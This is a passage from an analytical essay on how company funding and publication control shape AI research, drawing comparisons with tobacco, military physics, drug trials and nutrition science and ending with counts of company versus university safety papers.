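The share of papers that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 4 percent in 2016 and 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Public and nonprofit funders supported about half of the papers in the main sample, which covers 2018 to 2022.

| | Company funding | Public or nonprofit funding | No acknowledged funding |
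|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| Papers with "high citation impact" | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Average age of the work they cite | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |

The median company-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one. The medians are the most useful citation figures because a few famous papers can pull up a mean.

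The "high citation impact" percentages are much less informative because each group had a different threshold. They come from the *h5-index*, the largest number *h* for which a group has *h* papers from the past five years with at least *h* citations each. Company-funded papers had an h5-index of 570, which is 12 percent of 4,801. Publicly funded papers had an h5-index of 893, so they needed at least 893 citations to count, while company-funded papers needed only 570.

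Citations let companies influence researchers they don't pay. If most researchers in an area build on a company's paper, a newcomer will probably start there too. Some of the most cited company papers introduce tools, such as PyTorch, that academics need whatever they think of the company. Companies may also fund researchers who are already prominent. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, which means that funding type explains just under 2 percent of the variation in citations between papers, not the 13.3 percent they give.

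The "greater insularity" in the study's title refers to the tendency of company-funded papers to cite one another. They cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than papers on average did. But the tendency to cite papers with the same type of funding was even stronger among publicly funded papers and papers without acknowledged funding, so company-funded research was the least insular of the three by this measure.

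Company-funded papers had a small "recency bias". On average, they cited work about seven weeks newer than the work cited in publicly funded papers, and about three months newer than the work cited in papers without acknowledged funding. Some of the gap could be because nearly a third of the company-funded papers were about language, where the transformer had recently made a lot of older work obsolete.

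Acknowledgements leave out most of a company's involvement. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and they may not think of free computing, early access to a model or an old fellowship as funding. Company employees receive salaries rather than grants, so they have no particular reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder. According to the count Besiroglu and colleagues used, 38 percent of papers at leading conferences in 2020 had a company author, compared with the 11 percent that acknowledged company money. The two studies covered different conferences, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation.

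The fall after 2020 could mean that companies were cutting costs or that they needed conferences less. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-4 report on its own website, and researchers cited it anyway.

### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' support for AI ethics with the tobacco industry's support for medical research. In 1954, after magazines began reporting the link between smoking and lung cancer, American cigarette makers promised in a newspaper advertisement to cooperate with public health experts. They set up a research committee with respected scientific advisers. By 1986 the committee had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

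Much of that research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. Lawyers often made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive or smoking was dangerous. They preferred basic research on cancer, or studies of other possible causes, such as keeping birds as pets. The companies could then show juries a list of the universities they had supported.

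Technology companies increased their spending on AI ethics in the late 2010s, when their reputations were suffering and governments were considering new laws. They set up advisory councils, paid for research on fairness and founded the Partnership on AI, whose nonprofit members complained that they had no power. In 2017 Google dismissed a critical report on its academic funding partly because its rival Oracle had supported the organisation behind the report, which suggests that Google accepted that a funder's interests can influence research.

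The comparison with tobacco companies has weaknesses. Historians know what those companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents in the 1990s. No similar collection exists for AI ethics, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intended to manipulate academics. They also accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is harder to blame a recommendation algorithm for damage to democracy than to blame cigarettes for a death. Medical researchers could buy cigarettes in any shop, but AI researchers often need a company's cooperation to study its system. Avoiding all contact with the industry would therefore make some critical research impossible.

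"The Grey Hoodie Project" compares Big Tech to Big Tobacco partly for the effect on readers. Colleagues who saw early drafts had insisted that peer review was enough protection, and took the problem more seriously once the comparison had provoked a "negative gut reaction". That reaction is a reason to be careful with the comparison, but the tobacco case does answer the argument about peer review. A reviewer can find a mistake in a study of cancer cells, but cannot know that a company lawyer turned down a different study on smoking. If company money has a similar effect on AI ethics, one would look for it in missing topics rather than in bad papers.

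### When a company has to approve the paper

Companies hold back research that could help competitors, such as a new training method, or help criminals, such as a way to break into a system. The US National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their cryptography research, also for security reasons. Companies also hold back findings that are embarrassing. The same approval process can serve all of these purposes, so outsiders usually can't tell why a company blocked a paper.

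Google's best-known dispute began in 2020 with a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written it with colleagues and academics. Managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had left too little time for review. Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her.

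Dean's criticism of the paper was the kind reviewers often make. But when a journal rejects a paper, its authors can submit it elsewhere and keep their jobs. The paper was about a technology that Google was building into its products, and Reuters reported on the instructions about tone in the same month. It was therefore reasonable to suspect that Google wanted to avoid embarrassment, though this has not been proven.

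Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules to protect its competitive position. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, as summarised in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers that the laboratory considered strategic had to wait six months before publication. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

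The researchers also described decisions that competition does not explain. They said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). The first decision looks like an attempt to avoid embarrassment, and the second could reflect concern about security or reluctance to start a public quarrel. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

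Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left DeepMind for Anthropic a month before that report. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting approval to publish had become considerably harder over several years and that he had published only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". Outsiders would have seen no sign of a problem in his list of papers. Any study that counts publications has this weakness, because the count does not show how much effort a paper took to release or which papers less stubborn colleagues abandoned.

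As Carlini understood it, Anthropic's policy is to keep secret how it trains its best models and designs its products, but to publish safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received special assurances and did not know whether others would get them.

Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's harm to the economy, such as job losses, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

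The team's place in the company makes the complaint somewhat more credible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the team's head reported to OpenAI's chief of global affairs, whose job includes defending the company in public. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may be accurate, but readers can't know whether less welcome results went unpublished.

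Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, left in 2024. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on everything he thought important. A company can therefore discourage research by adding reviews that are each reasonable, even if no one decides to suppress a result. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also broke up his team and moved its members elsewhere.

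Meta's disputes concern how its products affect users. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave journalists internal research on Instagram. According to one slide, the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that among girls struggling with most other issues, more said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs said Meta had buried the study, but Meta said it had stopped the work because the method was flawed.

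Companies sometimes publish safety findings that make their own models look bad, so none of these cases proves a general policy of hiding bad news. The cases also rely heavily on accounts from people who left unhappily or were suing. In each case, the company had an interest in the result and also judged whether the research was good enough to release.

### Outside evaluators and staff who speak up

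In autumn 2026 the argument spread to outside evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI had invited to examine their models from inside the laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that until at least 5 October both companies were asking for strict control over what evaluators published.

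The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. These are ordinary precautions, but another person told Reuters that evaluators may need information a company considers secret to explain a risk. For example, a description of how a company trained a model might reveal both a valuable method and the source of a dangerous behaviour.

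Both companies disputed that they wanted a veto. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, though it kept the right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could tell readers if the cuts were large. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved forward (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

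OpenAI's offer to let evaluators disclose large cuts is useful because readers who know that a section is missing can ask about it or trust the report less. But when a company stops an employee's paper, outsiders generally don't learn that it existed.

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers warned that their dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Both could be right, since a company may have good grounds to enforce a confidentiality rule and its employees may still respond by telling outsiders less than the rule allows.

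In November 2026, Google DeepMind employees in London objected to legally binding limits on what they could say in public (Wilkins (2026), *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). They wanted to be released from confidentiality agreements so that they could discuss the risks of AI (The A.V. Club, *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*). Besides restricting papers, such agreements can prevent a researcher from explaining why a paper never appeared.

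### Carnegie Mellon's rule for military money

At universities, research for the Pentagon is often more open than research for a company. Carnegie Mellon, which gets a large part of its research money from the Defense Department, has barred restricted research from its academic departments since 1988. Its *Policy on Restricted Research* defines such research as anything classified, and any other project whose sponsor requires a publication delay of more than six months.

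Under Carnegie Mellon University's *Publication Policy*, a sponsor may ask a department to delay publication for up to six months so that a patent application can be filed. The sponsor may also have 30 days to check a paper for confidential information it supplied. In practice, according to the policy, the faculty normally accept a delay of no more than 30 days. These limits apply to both companies and the Pentagon.

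The rule also gives academics personal reasons to avoid secret projects. The university does not count unpublished restricted work toward promotions, and students cannot use it for academic credit. A committee reviews all restricted contracts each year and reports to the faculty and student senates.

The university allows restricted research in semi-autonomous units such as its Software Engineering Institute, and Widder and colleagues note that it can also approve such research in academic departments as an exception. It also allows unclassified work with a military purpose, such as its part in the Navy's planning system for ships.

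DeepMind's reported six-month embargo is no longer than the delay Carnegie Mellon allows a sponsor, but when it ends, a DeepMind researcher still needs the company's approval to publish, while a Carnegie Mellon professor does not need the sponsor's. The Pentagon can decline to renew a professor's grant, and its calls for proposals influence which questions the professor studies. But under this rule it can't suppress an unclassified result for being embarrassing.

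## What other sciences show about a funder's effect on research

Publication rules like Carnegie Mellon's don't govern which studies a sponsor funds, and in AI the effect of that choice is hard to separate from the effect of deep learning's success. Physics, medicine, nutrition and plant biology have had powerful outside funders for longer, so scholars have had time to study the effects.

A funder can influence which questions researchers ask, which is called *agenda bias*, and which answers they report, which is called *results bias* or the funding effect. Either can occur without the other. For example, a company may pick a convenient question and then leave scientists free to answer it.

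Nutrition research shows how a collection of sound studies can still mislead. Alice Fabbri, Taylor Holland and Lisa Bero examined projects sponsored by Coca-Cola and Mars. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40 percent of the projects dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of problems such as obesity, and 10 percent with highly processed food. Even if every project was honest and competent, a health official who read them all would find four on physical activity for every one on processed food, and might conclude that inactivity was the bigger problem only because scientists had studied it more often.

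*How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, a Cambridge University Press blog post on the study, concedes that such choices by food companies may be obvious. The percentages also cover only research the companies paid for. If public funders supported plenty of work on processed food, the evidence as a whole could still be balanced.

### Did military money change physics?

In 1987 the historian Paul Forman argued that military money had turned American physics towards techniques and devices after the Second World War. Defence agencies had the means to do this. They provided 96 percent of the money for academic physics in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, according to Forman's figures, cited in *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020).

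Forman's main example was quantum electronics, the study of masers and lasers, which amplify microwaves or light by making atoms or molecules release energy in step. In 1958, while Charles Townes was negotiating an Air Force contract for his work on masers, the Office of Naval Research asked him to organise a conference on the technological uses of this kind of physics. By 1964 the Air Force had counted more than 500 research groups working on lasers. Many were contractors attracted by the hope of profits as well as by military grants.

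In *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles replies to the claim that military funding diverted physics by arguing that there was no purer physics to divert. He agrees that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but says that physics flourished and diversified under them. Particle physics grew along with microelectronics, even though it had no obvious military product and microelectronics had many.

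These accounts can be reconciled, because a subject can grow quickly while its share of the field shrinks. If spending on particle physics rose fivefold while spending on all physics rose tenfold, Kevles could say that the subject was thriving, and Forman could say that its share had halved. Counts of papers and doctorates by subject, before and after the war, would show who was more accurate about shares.

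It would be harder to show that military money caused any shift. The best evidence would come from comparing similar physicists over time, some of whom gained or lost military support for reasons unrelated to their work. But defence agencies supplied 96 percent of the money, so there were hardly any American physicists without military support to compare with the rest. Physicists abroad had other funders, but many also had ruined laboratories and much less money.

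Even a perfect comparison could show only that physicists would have studied other things without the military, not that those things were better physics. Forman's word "distortion" implies both, and the second depends on what one thinks physics is for. That may be why historians of science "continue to trade barbs" over the word, as an essay in Berfrois put it long after the Cold War. The disagreement about whether military aims shaped ARPA's early AI laboratories also mixes fact and judgement.

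### When federal money falls and private money replaces it

Economists have since made a comparison close to the one missing from the physics dispute. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) linked grant records from 22 American universities to patents, biomedical papers and tax data. The records cover 2001 to 2017 and list every employee on every research grant.

The economists looked for federal programmes, each covering a narrow field, whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in one year and later recovered. Such a dip is more likely to come from pressure on the federal budget than from a lasting decline in the field's promise. They found 61 such programmes. About 1,300 people had relied on one of them for more than half of their funding, and the economists compared this group with about 16,700 people whose main programmes never had such a cut.

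| Outcome for affected researchers | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal research money | Down 28% |
| Research money from all sources | Down 14% |
| Private research money, in fields that normally get some | Up 29% |
| Biomedical papers | Down 15% |
| Biomedical papers on basic research | Down 26% |
| Biomedical papers that patents later cited | Up 29% |
| Yearly chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled, from an average of 0.23% |
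| Yearly chance of founding or joining a brand-new high-tech company | Down by about 80% of its average of 0.23% |

The cuts thus moved university scientists away from basic research and open publication and towards patents. The additional patents tended to have few citations and narrow uses. Of the patents owned by companies, over 40 percent belonged to a company that was funding the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance.

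Contracts offer a plausible explanation. Federal agencies usually claim no rights to what a scientist discovers, while companies negotiate broad rights to the results. A doctoral student with a federal grant can therefore start a business from an invention more easily than a student whose sponsor owns it.

Babina and colleagues also checked whether the affected fields had become less promising. Two results point to funding as the cause instead. Patenting and start-ups in the related parts of the wider economy did not change after the cuts, and the effects on patents and start-ups were concentrated among researchers who had not won a grant in the previous two years and so probably needed new money soon.

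It is less clear how much of the effect came from private money and how much from having less money overall. A shortage alone should have reduced patents along with papers, so the increase in patents suggests that the source of the money mattered. But the private share of an affected researcher's funding rose by only about three percentage points on average, and the study's private category includes nonprofits as well as companies. The 29 percent rise in private money is only weakly significant. The fall in total papers also loses significance under stricter statistical assumptions, though the fall in basic papers does not.

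The paper also opens with a case from computing. In 2004 the government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, and gave increased corporate funding of university research as one reason. If public agencies cut funding because companies are providing more, academics become more dependent on companies than they would if only corporate funding had changed.

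### Choosing questions that lead to products

Fabbri also led a broader review of how sponsors influence research agendas, which the University of Sydney (2018) announced on publication. She and her colleagues searched three databases for studies in any field up to September 2017 and found 36, which used quite different methods:

- Nineteen compared the topics that different sponsors funded. Companies tended to favour questions about products or activities they could sell.
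- Seven drew on companies' internal documents, which described strategies for reshaping whole fields to support the companies' legal and political positions.
- Ten used surveys or interviews. Researchers generally knew that sponsorship could affect their choice of priorities.

In Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, Fabbri says medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices that could earn a high income. Fabbri also says food companies fund research on single nutrients, which they can put into a product and advertise, more than research on whole diets.

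Cannabis research in Canada followed a similar pattern. A month after the country legalised the drug in October 2018, two universities announced professorships funded by cannabis companies. According to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, the topics included medicinal uses, plants suited to a cold climate, making the active compounds in a laboratory, and the role of cannabis in addressing the opioid crisis. These are reasonable subjects, but a health department funding the posts might have put dependence or road accidents first.

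The 36 studies agree on the direction of the effect, but their methods and subjects differ too much to calculate an average size. Comparing topics also cannot show that money changed anyone's plans, since companies may seek out scientists who already work on products. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that other research disagrees about whether company ties skew university agendas at all, and its criticism applies to both sides. Interviews can miss an effect because researchers may not notice what influences them. Studies of direct ties also miss scientists who follow an industry's interests without taking its money, as many language researchers did when they built on Google's BERT.

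The sociologist James Evans found a less familiar kind of agenda bias when he studied academic research on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that plant biologists use as a standard organism, and the companies that supported that research. Academics have reasons to work within an existing theory and refine it. Companies care less about theory, so Evans argued that they push their academic partners towards novel and speculative work. Sponsorship leads science "to know less about more", according to AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science*. Evans also used fieldwork on the plant's researchers and sponsors to examine openness and secrecy in *Industry collaboration, scientific sharing, and the dissemination of knowledge* (2010).

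Evans's finding seems to contradict the finding by Klinger and colleagues that company AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. The results may differ because the companies wanted different things. A plant has many genes that could each matter to a different product, whereas AI companies have found that one general method serves many products. The studies also measured different things, since Evans looked at academics with company partners and Klinger and colleagues counted papers with company authors. Company money therefore doesn't consistently broaden or narrow a science.

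Some research is never done because the people who need it can't fund it. In 2010 Scott Frickel, David Hess and four co-authors developed the idea of *undone science*, research that some group needs but no one with resources carries out. In one of their cases, people living near petrochemical plants collected air in home-made samplers when a plant released fumes. The residents could show that a chemical had been in the air, but official standards mostly dealt with average exposure over longer periods, and there was little research on how a short burst affected their health.

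The idea of undone science is useful because a count of published papers leaves out studies that nobody did. It is also easy to abuse, since any group can complain that its favourite question has been neglected. To make a convincing case, a group has to identify who needs the answer and what they would do with it, and show that the study was feasible. Funders are not to blame for questions that remain open because they are too hard. Undone science can also occur without a biased company. The neighbours of a chemical plant would have had the same problem if every funder had been interested in something else.

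### Company-sponsored trials report better results

Medicine has the best evidence on results bias, because scientists run thousands of similar trials and usually declare who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

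The reviewers expressed most results as *risk ratios*, meaning the frequency of an outcome in one group divided by its frequency in another. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies did.

| Company-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of the evidence |
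|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harm | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 | Not rated |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | Not rated |

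The interval for harm runs from well below one to nearly three, so it is unclear from the review whether sponsors affect what trials report about side effects. This gap makes the findings harder to apply to safety research.

Company-funded studies did better than the others at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment, and about as well on the other standard checks. Lundh and colleagues therefore concluded that the usual checklists for judging a trial do not detect the bias.

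A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by choosing an easy comparison. A 2006 overview of clinical trials, summarised in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, found that most company-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind can't show that a competitor's drug works better, so the bias comes largely from the choice of question. Sponsors may also leave unfavourable trials unpublished, and *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* adds that incomplete reporting can mislead even when a study's methods are good.

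Part of the difference may have an innocent explanation: companies abandon weak drugs early, so the drugs they pay to test in large trials may be better on average than those in other studies. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so the review cannot rule this out. But better drugs would not explain why the written conclusions of company-sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results.

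The size of the effect varies. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials with at least some company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded only by companies and in 80 percent of those that also had other funders. Both figures are probably high partly because doctors often cite trials of treatments that work. In nutrition the gap can be much smaller. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which company-funded studies had only 3.2 percent more positive findings than others.

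### How funding can bias a field of honest scientists

Company scientists often resent the suggestion that money has corrupted them, and they may be right that it hasn't, even if their field is biased. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes *industrial selection*, in which funders shift a field's findings by supporting scientists whose methods already suit the funders, without changing anyone's conduct.

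Their example is drugs for irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias. Arrhythmias set off most heart attacks, so many doctors in the 1980s believed that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed the idea in 1979, but he warned that the drugs could make some arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether they survived. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, judged a drug by whether it made the heartbeat more regular. They could measure that in days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more.

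Drug companies preferred to work with the second group. The companies had Morganroth chair a conference they arranged on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. One speaker there called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". With company money, these researchers published more, wrote textbooks and joined government advisory panels. Their quick method became the usual one, even among scientists without company funding. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

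In 1989 the investigators in a large randomised trial reported that the drugs increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more. Several company-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which makes it unlikely that they were hiding the danger.

Holman and Bruner note that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry. That supports their explanation but doesn't prove that money had no effect on him, because he might have changed his mind sooner without company funding. To show that selection could be enough on its own, they built a computer model in which funding cannot influence anyone's judgement.

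In the model, 20 researchers want to know whether giving a drug works better than giving no drug. The drug succeeds 45 percent of the time, and no drug succeeds 50 percent of the time. In each round, every researcher tries the option that seems better to them, usually 50 to 100 times, then updates their beliefs based on their own and their colleagues' results. The researchers measure success in different ways, some of which make the drug look better than it is and others worse.

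The company gives money to anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin. The money pays for more trials in each round, which gives colleagues more of that researcher's results to learn from. Now and then a researcher leaves and a newcomer takes over the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying a particular person is

Chance of copying researcher *k* = trials by *k* ÷ trials by all the remaining researchers

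If 19 researchers remain and each runs 75 trials, the newcomer has a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5 percent, of copying any one of them. If company money lets one of them run 175 trials, the newcomer's chance of copying that researcher rises to about 11 percent (175 ÷ 1,525). The funded methods spread over many rounds because their users train more successors.

In the simulations, the more money the company gave, the less likely the group was to settle on the better treatment. Industrial selection had no effect when everyone used the same method, because the company then had nothing to choose between. But even without a company, the whole group often settled on the worse treatment when the differences in method were large enough.

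In a simpler, invented example, half of all laboratories test a product with a method that finds harm 60 percent of the time, and the other half use one that finds harm 20 percent of the time. Each round of funding doubles the ratio of second-method to first-method laboratories, from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1.

| Round | Share using the 60% method | Share using the 20% method | Tests that report harm |
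|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 40% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 33% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 28% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 24% |

In the first round, for example, the figure is (1/3 × 60) + (2/3 × 20), or about 33 percent. The product has not become safer and no one has cheated. Either method could be right in this example, and if the first one raises many false alarms, the field has become more accurate by luck. But the field's answer changed because of money, not because anyone learned which method was better.

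An auditor could easily miss this. If funded and unfunded laboratories that use the same method report harm equally often, a comparison that controls for method will show no funding effect. Disclosure rules would not help much either, since every laboratory could truthfully name its sponsor and say the sponsor had never interfered.

Public money can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added to their model a government agency that supported the most productive researchers. Company money had already made its recipients more productive, so they often won government grants too, and the group became less likely to reach the right answer. The agency improved the group's chances when it ignored company-funded work in judging productivity. They admit that such a policy would be unpopular, and it could penalise good scientists for having had a sponsor.

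### What carries over to AI

AI safety research meets the conditions for industrial selection. Researchers disagree about how to measure harm, productive researchers win jobs and grants, and companies can choose whom to give money, computing time or early access to a model. An automated test that runs in an afternoon has some of the appeal of the quick heartbeat measurements, while following a model's users for a year is closer to counting deaths. Companies could make the quick test standard just by supporting researchers who already prefer it. A public agency that rewards long publication lists might then favour the same researchers. But ignoring all company-supported work would mean ignoring much of the best research on large models.

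Nobody can yet repeat the Cochrane comparison for AI with much confidence. Drug trials are similar enough to pool, and most reports name their funders. AI researchers often leave company help out of their acknowledgements, and they seldom test the same model in the same way. A comparison would also need enough independent studies of the same models, and outsiders can't do those studies if the work requires access that only the developer can give.

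The biggest difference is that an AI company often does the research itself. Babina and colleagues studied university researchers, and the companies in Holman and Bruner's account could only give or withhold resources. An AI company can hire the scientist, assign the project, supply the model and approve the paper. It still selects researchers when it decides whom to hire and which team gets the chips, but it can also tell an employee to work on something else. The Cochrane review is more relevant here because it covers studies that companies ran as well as those they only paid for, though its averages do not separate the two.

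The direction of any bias is also harder to predict in AI research than in drug trials. A drug company usually wants a trial to find that its product works. An AI company has reasons to look for some faults in its own models, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. Company money may therefore produce a lot of frank research on those faults while other harms go unstudied.

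## Which safety questions companies publish on

AI companies publish a lot of *pre-deployment research*, which studies a model under laboratory conditions, and much less *post-deployment research*, which studies a model's effects once people use it. Three teams counted company papers on safety and related subjects, and each found them concentrated on a few topics. But universities neglect many of the same questions, and much of what companies learn about their models never becomes a paper.

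### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, an open research database. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so the team added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They did not do this for Meta, so they probably undercount its output.

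A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation" cut the collection roughly in half. An OpenAI language model then screened the remaining papers by title and abstract, leaving 1,178 on safety and reliability, of which 383 came from companies and 795 from universities. A language model also assigned each paper to one of eight topics.

For most of their comparisons, Strauss and colleagues used a *fractional count*, which credits each institution with its share of a paper's authors. If a paper has ten authors, two at OpenAI and five at Stanford, OpenAI gets 0.2 of a paper and Stanford gets 0.5. They divided citations the same way. This method prevents a company from getting credit for a whole paper because one employee is on a long author list, but it gives the person who ran the project no more weight than someone who commented on a draft. By this count, the companies had 255 safety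 papers and the universities had 438.

The next table covers all the generative AI papers, including those on safety.

| | Citations per paper | Papers (fractional count) | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind, including the rest of Google | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
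| All five companies | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| All six universities | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

The average company paper received three to four times as many citations as the average university paper, but the gap varied widely. Microsoft's average was barely above the University of Washington's 30. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities, although only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than every one of them.

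The true gap is probably wider, because the data omit OpenAI's best-known paper on training models with human feedback. That paper has about 13,000 citations, and including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters. Another 43 papers have no citation count.

Google accounts for 63 percent of the company papers in the table, so the company totals mostly reflect what Google publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI together contribute about 8 percent.

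### Which topics the companies chose

Strauss and colleagues found that company safety papers were increasingly about testing and evaluation or *alignment*, which is research on making a model pursue what its developers or users intend. Policy and the risks of models already in use remained low priorities, and there was very little on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

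The boundaries between these topics are less clear than they appear from the counts. Each paper could have only one label. The definition of post-deployment risks includes *sycophancy*, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, but several papers on sycophancy and persuasion were placed under alignment or other topics. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to sort the papers, but they name three different models as the one used and do not report checking its labels against a human reader's.

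The team used two language models to estimate how many of the testing papers dealt with real use, and the estimates ranged from roughly 15 to 35 percent. Both models left many papers unclassified, and one assigned most of those to pre-deployment research only when prompted further. This is weak evidence that testing research mostly studies systems before deployment. In these classifications, the split was about the same for companies and universities.

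### Risks in everyday use

Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to eight areas of risk. Their counts are in the second and third columns below. The rates per 1,000 papers, calculated from those counts, adjust for the universities' larger output.

| Risk area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Share that is safety research |
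|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 18% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 55% |
| Behaviour, including persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 94% |

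The clearest gaps in company research were on misinformation and medicine, where universities published at between two and three times the companies' rate. Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate. Both sectors published about equally little on persuasion and other behaviour, disclosure, and copyright.

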